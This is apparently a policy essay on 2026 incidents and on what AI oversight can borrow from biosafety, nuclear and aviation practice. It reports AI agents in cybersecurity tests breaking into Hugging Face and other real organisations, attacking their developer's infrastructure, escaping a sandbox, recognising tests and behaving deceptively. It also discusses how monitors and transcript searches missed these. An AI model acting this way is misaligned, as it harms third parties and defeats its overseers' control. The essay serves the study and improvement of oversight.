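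The test gave the agents a reason to keep going, because its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from this group. OpenAI had turned off many of the usual safeguards, as testers often do. It later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. The test was therefore more dangerous than ordinary use, but OpenAI watched it less closely because its monitoring of models' written reasoning didn't cover these tests.

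OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company improved the monitor using what it learned from the same incident, so the calculation is a poor guide to how the monitor would handle a new kind of incident. The June alert also shows that a warning doesn't help much if the people who receive it let the work continue.

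OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face after a 19 July alert about its own systems, not by watching for attacks on outsiders. Staff then found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its evidence, so it might well have traced the attack without OpenAI's help, though that would have taken longer.

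Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it acted quickly. It blocked the test on 20 July and announced its role the next day. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down, and on 25 July the company ended all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July someone found another version from the same family still running. An up-to-date register, or a system like Control Room, would have made that less likely.

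OpenAI now promises clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Presumably not everyone understood these powers in July. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that European reporting rules might not cover the model mainly responsible, which was only for internal research.

### OpenAI slows its training

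Less than three weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI found that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity abilities. This time OpenAI tightened its controls because the model might have reached a threshold, without waiting for it to cause an accident.

The announcements that followed were easy to misread as one general halt. Mowshowitz, the blogger who publishes as thezvi, distinguishes three pauses:

- OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks while it strengthened their environments and extended monitoring.
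- It paused a significant number of Astra jobs that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements.
- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for a later model, on hold with no announced end date.

By 26 August OpenAI was slowly restarting some research. The largest run was still on hold while the company used smaller experiments to test its safeguards and look for evidence that its models were aligned.

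Only the restrictions on Astra followed directly from the cybersecurity threshold. The other two pauses had more to do with the models' behaviour. Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". The Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for models' capabilities but not for misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to go beyond the framework. So when its executives held back the largest run, which may have been their most expensive decision, no fixed rule required it. They deserve some credit for that, but they can also restart the run on their own judgment.

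In September, OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, as Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

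This is a better example of internal oversight than the response to the break-in. The company tested a finished product before selling it, found a problem, and abandoned the release. Alignment tests can miss a great deal, as the Hugging Face case had shown, but failing one is still a good reason to withhold a product.

### Anthropic searches its records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar incidents in its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, which it disclosed on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

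In each case Anthropic had asked Claude to break into a fictional company's computers and told it that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, Claude did have access, and it broke into three real organisations. In the most serious incident, it reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that they were real but continued. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but talked itself out of it, and an unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the newest model behaved best, but acknowledges that three incidents under different conditions can't establish a trend.

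As a test of oversight, the slow detection is more worrying than the models' behaviour. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed it for about three months. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. Spot checks probably wouldn't have helped, because the incidents accounted for only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched. Someone who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one of the six.

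The search also missed a set of tests with internet access, because the AI agents Anthropic used to choose which transcripts to examine overlooked them. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search that followed, covering about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

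Finding the known incidents is a useful check on the method, but it is weaker evidence that the method would find an unfamiliar kind of incident, particularly one that left no web address in the transcript. Anthropic was also using Claude to search for Claude's misbehaviour. People could not practically read all 481 million transcripts, but they could plant invented incidents among them and count how many the search found.

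The next public test of Anthropic's willingness to stop came on 30 November, with the delay of at least six weeks that Amodei attributed mainly to inadequate misuse classifiers. The delay affected staff as well as customers. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also held back "full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened monitoring.

### The argument in Anthropic's risk report

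Between the transcript search and the delay, Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report. The 186-page report covers the company's models up to 15 July. Its best-known conclusion is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, whereas Anthropic had called it "very low" in February.

Anthropic supports this conclusion with eight claims, which fit together roughly as follows:

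1. The models probably can't do much serious harm without somebody noticing.
2. The bad behaviour that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.
3. It is very unlikely that a model has severe bad aims in most situations and that Anthropic has missed them.
4. A model might behave badly only in particular situations, but the expected harm from this is low.
5. If known misbehaviour, or misbehaviour limited to particular situations, did threaten a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent it.
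6. The safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe caused by a model with hidden bad aims in most situations.
7. Anthropic has considered the important ways in which a catastrophe could happen.
8. There is little risk that somebody has deliberately trained a model to be misaligned.

The sixth claim is cautious. Anthropic has least confidence in its safeguards against the most dangerous kind of model, so it relies heavily on the first and third claims, that the models lack the ability and the aims.

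For the third claim, Anthropic combines its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it made models misaligned on purpose, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each kind of evidence alone supports only a conclusion such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can support "very unlikely" only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could undermine several kinds of evidence at once. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models grow.

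The report also disclosed some embarrassing lapses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* highlights one of them. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on conversations with contractors. The gap began the same month Anthropic activated ASL-3, the case in which its policy seemed to have worked well. Contractors are probably less likely to misuse a model than anonymous members of the public, and ordinary customers still had the protection. But for eleven months the company failed to apply an important safeguard everywhere it should have, and outsiders had no way to find out.

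Anthropic's account of its lapses also included a group of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, and a training run that had directly taught a model misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz mentions that the company had to rewind part of Mythos's training because of an alignment mistake. Rewinding a run takes time and computing power. This is another case of staff correcting a model before release, but it received far less attention than OpenAI's pauses.

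### What METR agreed with

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training.

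This difference matters because limited capabilities stop being a safeguard as models improve. A model that can't carry out a long, complicated plan without being caught is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even if its aims are bad and the tests of its aims are worthless. Alignment and monitoring could keep a more capable model safe, but METR was much less impressed by the evidence for those. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Some examples in the confidential version made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

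METR couldn't check most of this for itself. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, so they had to rely on Anthropic's account of its tests and monitoring. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments. Their conclusion applied to models that existed in mid-July, more than three months earlier.

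METR had much better access for another review, published in November, of the report's section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outside reviewer with extensive internal data was therefore less confident than Anthropic that the models were below the threshold the company had set.

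Readers can't easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic may have had good reason, since competitors would value details of how it speeds up research. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it added that much of the removed evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

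### What raised each alarm

The table leaves out problems that the companies found but didn't treat as a reason to stop work.

| Case | What raised the alarm | Who decided | How long it took | Cost the company accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face break-in | A staff sighting, routine monitoring, and then information from Hugging Face | On-call staff in June; a wider group of responders in July | Almost eight weeks from the first sighting | Loss of a research model and its derivatives |
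| OpenAI: restrictions on Astra | A capability threshold | OpenAI, without naming the person responsible | Days | Many paused jobs, and monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing it covers |
| OpenAI: wider training pauses | The break-in and signs of misalignment | OpenAI's leadership | Less than a month after the link to Hugging Face | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and a longer delay to the largest run |
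| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests before release | OpenAI; its safety chief explained the reasons | Before the planned release | The October launch |
| Anthropic: cybersecurity tests | An audit, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic, without naming the person responsible | Up to seven months after an incident, but the tests stopped on the first day of the search | A halt to all its cybersecurity tests |
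| Anthropic: November delay | Classifiers below the company's own standard | Amodei announced it for the company | Not public | At least six weeks, with limited internal use |

Both companies acted within days once senior people recognised a serious problem, but they were much slower to recognise one, especially in work that nobody was checking closely. Thresholds and pre-release tests caught problems with models that OpenAI was already examining as products. Only accidents and a search of old records revealed what had happened in research and testing.

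### Responsible decisions or self-interest?

The more favourable interpretation is that the companies have now shown they can stop. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, the former OpenAI director Helen Toner welcomed OpenAI's pause as a possible guide for handling later safety concerns. OpenAI gave up a product launch, and Anthropic reported break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed, although it could have fixed the tests and kept quiet. The companies would probably have behaved differently if they cared only about the next quarter's results.

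Sceptics reply that the companies were mostly protecting themselves. Joshua Saxe, quoted by Mowshowitz, described OpenAI as "a rational microeconomic actor pursuing its self interest". A developer doesn't want models that attack its own network, cheat on their tasks and expose it to lawsuits. It also needs to keep its staff. Several senior safety staff had already left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that without a pause, more of its researchers would have left.

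OpenAI's behaviour during the break-in fits the sceptical view fairly well. In late May and June, when its agents were breaking rules without obvious damage to the company, nobody stopped them. When the agents disabled a server, staff fixed it. OpenAI shut down the model after the agents had taken over part of OpenAI's infrastructure and Hugging Face was investigating. But staff also understood more at each stage, which could explain the same sequence. OpenAI could help distinguish the two explanations by publishing what the responders wrote in June.

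Self-interest is a less complete explanation of Anthropic's delay. Poor classifiers might have led to a scandal, but the company could have released the model with the classifiers it had and improved them later. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an exchange in which Amodei argued that such costly choices outweighed the company's mistakes. His critic, Nathan Calvin, pointed to, among other things, the weaker promise to pause and a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were mainly the result of misconfiguration, a position it later retreated from. Both accounts can be accurate, because a company may accept a delay of several weeks while refusing to bind itself to a longer one.

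Oversight can work even when people act out of self-interest, and it's good if dangerous models are also bad for business. But some risks wouldn't hurt the developer until much later, if at all. For example, a model might subtly distort safety research without crashing a server or annoying a customer. The cases from 2026 give little reason to think that a company would notice such a problem quickly, and they don't show whether it would accept a year-long pause to fix one.

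*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises OpenAI's technical report for including almost none of its employees' reasoning. We don't know whether anyone argued for stopping the test in June, or how often staff at either company have asked for a pause and been refused. A few well-publicised stops could represent nearly every serious request or a small fraction of them. Johnson writes that models from Google and Meta escaped from tests during the same summer, but those companies' responses have received less public examination.

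*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A model could score well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them. More transparency from the companies would let outsiders find mistakes in Anthropic's reasoning, but METR's conclusion that the risk was low would still be a best guess.

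The independent bodies at both companies also remain largely untested. OpenAI's technical report describes its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee as part of the process that reviewed the investigation and repairs, but doesn't credit either with ordering a stop. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but didn't. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a power to stop which nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have now used their power to stop models, but there is no comparable public example of a board committee or trust stopping a model that the executives wanted to continue.

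## Which practices from other fields transfer to AI, and which do not?

AI developers and governments have already borrowed several practices from older fields. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on biosafety levels, and OpenAI hopes that its safety cases will one day be as rigorous as those for reactors and aircraft. China's 2026 measures on the ethical review of AI require institutional committees and tiered review, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026).

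A practice can depend on unstated assumptions about the field it came from. The NIH Guidelines, for instance, largely assume that harmless bacteria won't become dangerous while everyone follows the approved plan. One way to find such assumptions is to try the procedure on an AI project.

### Larch goes before a biosafety committee

Suppose the developer of Larch, the imaginary model, used the biosafety committee procedure for its reinforcement learning run. The research director could fill in most of the registration form with rough equivalents, such as the starting checkpoint for the organism, the two million coding tasks for the inserted gene, and the sandbox for the containment.

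The first difficulty is the form's line for the expected protein. A student who inserts a jellyfish gene knows which protein the bacteria should make, because the gene specifies it. The coding tasks don't specify what Larch will be able to do, so the director can only forecast that it will probably reach High in cybersecurity, with a 5% chance of reaching Critical.

The committee then has to choose a class. If it goes by the most likely result, Larch gets a sandbox built for a High model. But a company that did 20 such runs, each with an independent 5% chance of Critical, would have about a 64% chance of producing at least one Critical model in a sandbox that wasn't built for it. If the committee goes by the worst plausible result, nearly every large run needs the strictest containment. Biosafety committees face this choice less often, because they can usually look up the organism's risk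 group.

Next, the members read the plan. At a minute per task, two million tasks would take about 33,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for each of five members, so they would have to take a sample. If 200 of the tasks rewarded cheating, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 10% chance of including any of them. An AI reviewer could read every task, but the committee would then have to judge the reviewer as well.

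Once the committee approves the run and training starts, the procedure could miss a new danger. The NIH Guidelines require fresh approval for significant changes, but in biology a significant change is usually something a researcher does, such as switching from a harmless strain to *Salmonella*. Larch can move into a higher class while everyone follows the approved plan. It may match what the committee reviewed on the first day and be able to break out of its sandbox a month later. No one would request fresh approval, because the plan hasn't changed. If the committee waited a year to review the project again, Larch might already have spent months writing the company's code and grading the next model's work.

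Biosafety review fits AI work best when the danger is obvious from the plan, so it would have been more useful before the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. That test involved hundreds of hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, which a committee could have classified as hazardous without any forecast. A member might well have asked whether the sandboxes shared a server.

### Arguments about the analogy

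*Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, a forum post, argues that the differences between the two fields are "much more compelling" than the similarities. A pathogen attacks bodies, which change little and which medicine understands fairly well. An AI system could cause harm through computers, infrastructure, the economy or politics. The post adds that biologists have safety standards and a known place to send reports, while AI researchers had neither when the post was published. It also says biologists have a personal reason to follow safety rules, which protect them from infection.

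The range of possible targets makes an AI accident harder to prepare for, but a committee can still check a sandbox. The lack of standards is a reason to write some, and companies have started. For example, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers critical safety incidents and how to report them outside the company. The point about personal safety is harder to answer, because an engineer who weakens a sandbox won't get sick as a result. The company has to encourage caution in other ways, such as through promotion and discipline.

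The post accepts that comparisons can still be useful if people understand their limits. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, defends them at greater length after reviewing 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Researchers in this literature often acknowledge that AI is software, that it develops faster and that private companies dominate it, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. Hatz argues that a comparison can be valuable because of such differences. If a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI, it's useful to learn that before anyone copies it. This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't tell us which nuclear practices to adopt.

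Defenders of the biological analogy can also point out that biology is less predictable than the critics imply. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2006 National Academies report on engineered pathogens. Evolution often favours germs that don't kill their hosts too quickly, but laboratories don't have that constraint, so according to the report it is reasonable to expect that people could make a germ as virulent as any natural one, and perhaps far worse. Because an organism that doesn't exist yet has no listed risk group, biologists already have to guess the risk, test carefully and stop if the result is worse than expected, as AI developers do.

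AI developers have some advantages over other fields. They can keep complete records of what a model did, whereas biology labs don't record everything a researcher does. They can also restore an earlier version of a model and rerun the same test. OpenAI did something similar in 2026 after a model designed for long tasks misbehaved during internal use. It recreated a small set of the situations where this had happened and reran them with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the remaining cases to be low-severity. The replays weren't exact, because the model's behaviour is partly random and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every situation perfectly.

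Repetition also helps investigators find causes. According to 卜, OpenAI's September guidelines call for investigators to remove parts of the training process and see whether the misbehaviour disappears, or to sample the model's behaviour again. A laboratory investigating an infection can rarely run such controlled tests. But records are useful only if someone examines them, and Anthropic had transcripts of its models' break-ins for months before it noticed. Repeating a test also may not help if the model recognises it, because the model can give the same misleading result every time.

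### Copies and scale

Copying is a more serious difference. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while an AI model can be copied cheaply once someone releases its parameters. Pathogens also replicate, but anyone with a copy of a model can change it, often for much less than it cost to train. Pannu and colleagues describe an academic group that trained a model on genomes but left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. Within a few weeks of the model's publication, other scientists had trained it on such viruses.

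Even if nobody steals or publishes a model, its developer may run many copies at once. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in a million tasks. A trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 0.1% chance of revealing this, but a company running ten million tasks a day should expect about ten such actions daily.

Biology's ten-litre limit applies even to harmless bacteria. An AI company could similarly require a new review whenever the use of a model grew tenfold. The tenfold threshold would be arbitrary, as the ten-litre limit is, but it would be easy to check.

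### Learning from the select agent programme

In *Catching bugs*, written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) make a detailed case for learning from the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates dangerous biological agents and toxins. They chose the program because its problems resemble those of AI regulation: the technology changes quickly, the worst risks are hard to forecast, and some of the danger arises during research.

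Anderson-Samways and Acharya think the programme has probably made biology safer. Between 2003 and 2016 it suspended or revoked the registrations of ten organisations, and about 300 were registered in 2016. Between 2014 and 2021 it received 113 requests to run experiments that might need special permission. Of these, 20 met the definition of a restricted experiment, and officials refused eight of the 20. The three former CDC officials they interviewed all considered the registration process effective.

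These figures don't show how many accidents the programme prevented, and former officials may be inclined to think well of it. But the refusals are useful evidence that a government body can examine a serious scientific proposal, reject it and enforce the decision. No comparable outside body has a public record of doing that to an AI developer.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya conclude from this record that governments could license AI research and development if they limited the requirement to the riskiest work. They propose that trained government inspectors do most of the checking, with advice from outside experts, and that inspections combine fixed checklists for known dangers with a separate assessment of each project.

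The proposed licence, modelled on the select agent programme, would make more sense for reinforcement learning and later work than for pretraining. One interviewee explained that cars and financial products cause harm mainly once they are finished, whereas a select agent is a dangerous ingredient that researchers handle from the start. Before pretraining, an AI developer may have only a lot of computer chips and data, which are mostly harmless. After pretraining, it has a checkpoint that someone could steal or another team could train to carry out cyberattacks. For pretraining, a regulator would have to rely on a cruder trigger, such as computing power.

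The list of agents is harder to copy because every new frontier model is, in effect, an agent not yet on the list. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider the list a weakness even in biology and prefer the Canadian system. A Canadian laboratory needs a licence for a much wider range of work with human pathogens, and its application must include a plan for controlling the risks, among them those from organisms the laboratory might engineer. Canada also keeps a list of especially dangerous agents, but they account for only 0.2% of regulated laboratory work.

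Assessing each project requires someone who can predict what will happen. In 2010 a committee of the US National Research Council considered whether officials could replace the select agent list with predictions from genetic sequences. It concluded that predictions certain enough for regulation were decades away. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think AI may have the same problem, and suggest slowing or pausing development when nobody can make a good enough prediction. That is sensible, but the select agent programme still offers no way to decide whether a new AI system is safe, even if it can be a model for licensing and inspections.

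Speed is another problem. The 113 requests average about 14 a year, far fewer than the runs and tests at a large AI company. One interviewee's colleague faced a year's wait for registration, and a developer could release several models in that time. An AI regulator would also struggle to hire inspectors because companies pay AI specialists much more.

The small number of companies should partly make up for this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests focusing on the five to ten biggest companies, which depend on huge, visible infrastructure. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that having few firms makes frontier development "relatively legible to the law". An inspector who visited only one company could get to know it much better than anyone could know 300 laboratories.

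Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a study of about 2,250 violations, which found that the programme's unannounced inspections revealed more high-risk violations than scheduled ones. Laboratories could tidy up before a visit they knew about. Anderson-Samways and Acharya doubted that surprise would matter as much for AI, because a company could train a model to pass a known test whenever the test took place. But surprise has become more relevant since 2023, because some models now recognise tests. A fairly close equivalent to a surprise inspection is a test that the model can't distinguish from ordinary work. Developers could build such tests from real tasks and keep them secret, including from the team training the model.

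### Tiers by hazard

Biosafety tiers work largely because researchers have already studied the organisms. *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, a forum post about the US biosafety manual, notes that the manual includes detailed risk assessments of particular biological agents. A laboratory that starts working with one of these agents can use what other people have learned about it, sometimes by becoming infected.

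Some AI systems are easy to grade for risk before they are trained. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* gives chess-playing bots as an example of the lowest level. A frontier model is much harder to grade because training may give it abilities its developers didn't plan. The risk also depends on what the model can access, so the same model is more dangerous if it has a company's passwords.

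An AI tier should therefore be provisional. The company could set it from a forecast, choose the higher level when unsure, and reconsider it after new tests or a change in permissions. Anthropic and OpenAI have both applied stricter safeguards before they knew that a model needed them.

Training data is easier to grade than a model because it exists before training begins. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels, which would set stricter controls on biological datasets that could do more harm in combination with AI. A committee could treat such a dataset much as it treats a microbe, but it would still miss dangerous abilities that a model gained from data that seemed harmless.

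AI developers also don't know how to build all the safeguards that their highest tiers would need. A report by the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic cites, describes the strictest of its security standards for AI models as "currently not possible". The scientists at Asilomar faced a similar problem and decided that some experiments shouldn't go ahead with the containment they had. A company that defines a tier for which it has no adequate safeguards needs the same default of not going ahead.

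### Review before work starts

Early review works well when the plan determines most of the danger and reviewers see few enough plans to think about each one. In AI, both conditions hold for hacking tests, sandboxes and access to hazardous data, but much less for a model's abilities, as Larch's run showed.

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) identifies two further difficulties with controlling AI research. In the "composition problem", two projects are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, one team might improve Larch's ability to work unsupervised for days, and another might give it access to the company's cloud accounts. A committee that considered each request separately could reasonably approve both. In the "slow drip problem", research progresses in such small steps that it is hard to say which one made it dangerous.

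Companies can reduce the risk that individually safe parts combine into an unsafe system by reviewing the whole system, including its tools and permissions, whenever a team changes one part. For risks that build up gradually, the staged start-up of a nuclear reactor is a better pattern than a single approval. An AI company could similarly limit how many tasks a model does and what it can access until the results from one stage justify the next. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also calls for reviewing AI-enabled biology projects both before they begin and while they are under way.

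### Registration

A register works if people know what they have and can describe it on a short form. AI developers are well placed to meet this condition because almost all their work passes through computers that can record it. Their software could also block unregistered jobs, whereas a laboratory freezer can't stop someone from storing an unregistered sample. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of creating "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development activities.

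Information about data is the most likely to be missing. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that computing power use can reveal that a model was trained, but not what it learned from. The paper proposes that developers state before training which data they will collect, how they will combine sources and rank outputs, and what the resulting system might plausibly lead to. The last is another uncertain forecast, but the others are facts about the plan and belong in the register.

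A company's register can't track a stolen copy of a model. Biologists' registers can't track a stolen vial either, but that hasn't made them useless. Governments would find it harder to look for unregistered AI work, though. Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive.

### A safety officer

A biosafety officer needs access to every laboratory and needs the institution to take their objections seriously. The "responsible official" at a select agent laboratory also trains staff and holds drills at least once a year. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more senior duties, such as approving risk reports, so the company would need deputies for the daily work. At any AI company, the people doing this work should be able to open the logs of any job and pause it without asking the team that runs it.

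Access to information isn't enough by itself. Dugway, a US Army facility, shipped anthrax that was supposed to be safe after ignoring its own tests, which showed that its attempts to reduce the contamination had failed. An officer with the power to stop shipments might have prevented this, but only if the facility's leaders didn't overrule them.

Drills would be one of the easiest practices to adopt because they require no new science. A company could plant a convincing false alert at three in the morning and record who responded and how long it took to stop the job. A drill at OpenAI in the spring of 2026 might have revealed that staff weren't clear about who could stop a test.

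### Outside committee members

Biosafety committees include outsiders partly because people who live near a laboratory could be harmed if something escaped. Living near an AI developer doesn't determine who is at risk in the same way. When OpenAI's agents broke out, they attacked another company's servers, and nobody had asked that company whether it accepted the risk.

An AI committee could instead include people from groups that a model might harm, such as a hospital's head of cybersecurity or a public health official. It would also need technical experts without a stake in the company. They may be hard to find, because many people who understand the models work for a developer, own shares in one or hope to be hired by one. For that reason, the company's executives shouldn't choose the outside members.

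Asking outsiders for advice is much weaker than giving them a seat. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for outside experts' opinions, but Stelling and colleagues scored it 25% on their criterion for a board committee that oversees risk decisions, because Anthropic's board had a role but no such committee. The ethics boards that review research on people have a more useful power. They can suspend or end research they previously approved, as Ovadya and Whittlestone note.

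Secrecy would also be a problem. NIH expects institutions to post approved minutes, but public minutes about a weak sandbox could help an attacker. An AI company could publish the votes and general reasons after fixing the weakness. Outside members would need to see the full documents when they vote, or they would have to rely on what executives chose to tell them.

### Containment

Biological containment depends on the organism not looking for a way out. Bacteria can leak through a damaged filter, but they don't search for one, so a safety cabinet that works this year should still work next year if someone maintains it.

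An AI sandbox that contained earlier models can fail to contain a newer one. OpenAI put a model built for long tasks into limited internal use, and it found a way around its sandbox in about an hour and posted a result on a public website. Earlier models had given up at such obstacles. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. This leak seems to have been harmless, but OpenAI couldn't have taken the information back if it had been dangerous.

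Useful models also need more contact with the outside world than laboratory pathogens do. A model may need permission to install software or read a company's messages, and each permission that makes it more useful adds a route that the developer has to guard.

AI containment therefore needs several layers and constant testing. OpenAI now designs its network controls so that breaking into one job or service shouldn't by itself open a path to the internet or to the company's other networks. A developer should retest its sandboxes for each new generation of models, because a sandbox's success in containing the last generation is weak evidence that it will contain the next. It also needs monitoring and a way to stop the model in case the barriers fail.

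The other half of biological containment is to use weakened strains. The closest equivalent in AI is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. This may work reasonably well while the developer controls the model, but the genome model shows how easily someone can undo it once the model is published.

### Reporting accidents and near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Reporting near misses works if people can recognise them, know whom to tell and don't expect punishment for an honest mistake. American pilots can report safety problems to a system run by NASA rather than the FAA, the agency that can penalise them. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty.

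AI developers could collect near misses more easily than biologists can. A biologist who almost pricks herself with a needle may be the only person who knows, whereas a sandbox that blocks a model's attempt to reach the internet can log the attempt automatically. Developers are likely to get too many reports, so they need agreed definitions of a near miss. Hatz cites a proposal that AI developers decide in advance which events to report. Otherwise, staff would have to decide during an incident, when they have the most reason to call it minor.

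GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a central register of incidents and near misses in biology that uses AI, building on the select agent programme's reporting system. A similar register could cover AI development itself. There is some evidence that it would help, because Anthropic began searching for break-ins by its own models two days after OpenAI disclosed one. If the companies had been sharing near misses in May, Anthropic might have started looking before July.

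Competition makes it harder for AI companies to share incident reports. Biologists may hope to learn from a rival's accident, but an AI company may also use one to win customers. A neutral body could receive the reports and remove the company's name from those about minor incidents before sharing them. Victims of a serious incident should still learn who was responsible, and OpenAI's guidelines call for telling affected outsiders as soon as possible.

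### Taking away the money or the licence

NIH can credibly threaten to withdraw funding because universities depend on it and NIH doesn't lose a profitable product when a project stops. It has rarely used this power, but university administrators know that it could. The leading AI developers rely mainly on investors and customers, most of whom want the next model released. The 2026 American policy on high-risk biology has the same weakness, since it encourages but does not require institutions without federal funding to adopt its oversight.

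GovAI suggests that insurers and investors check biosafety standards before they support laboratories that use AI. They could also check an AI developer's safeguards. An insurer might be fairly strict, because it would pay for an accident. But an investor who profits from a launch is a poor substitute for a public funder, and no ordinary insurance policy could cover a catastrophe.

Losing a licence would affect a company however rich its investors were, but a government would first have to create the licence. Having few developers makes inspection easier, but it would also make this penalty harder to use. Officials could suspend ten of about 300 laboratories without ending research on select agents. Suspending one of five leading AI companies could disrupt millions of customers, and officials might worry about helping a foreign competitor. Ovadya and Whittlestone call a version of this worry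 the "defector problem", in which those who ignore a restriction gain an advantage over those who respect it.

Regulators would probably find it easier to use penalties smaller than revoking a company's whole licence. They could bar the company from one kind of training run, or from giving a model more access until the company had fixed a problem. Similarly, the NIH Guidelines let NIH require its own approval for an institution's future projects. Regulators could still revoke the whole licence for repeated violations.

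### Verdicts

| Practice | What makes it work in its home field | Does AI meet the condition? | Main change needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers by hazard | Somebody has already studied the agent | Only partly, because tests often come after training | Provisional tiers that can rise with new results or permissions | Transfers with changes |
| Review before work starts | The plan determines most of the danger | Yes for sandboxes and hacking tests; no for new abilities | Further approvals during training and as use grows | Transfers with changes |
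| Registration | People can describe what they have | Yes, and software can enforce it | Little, beyond recording data and links between models | Transfers |
| Safety officer | Access to the work and support from the institution | Access is easy to provide; support depends on the company | Little, beyond access to logs and the power to pause jobs | Transfers |
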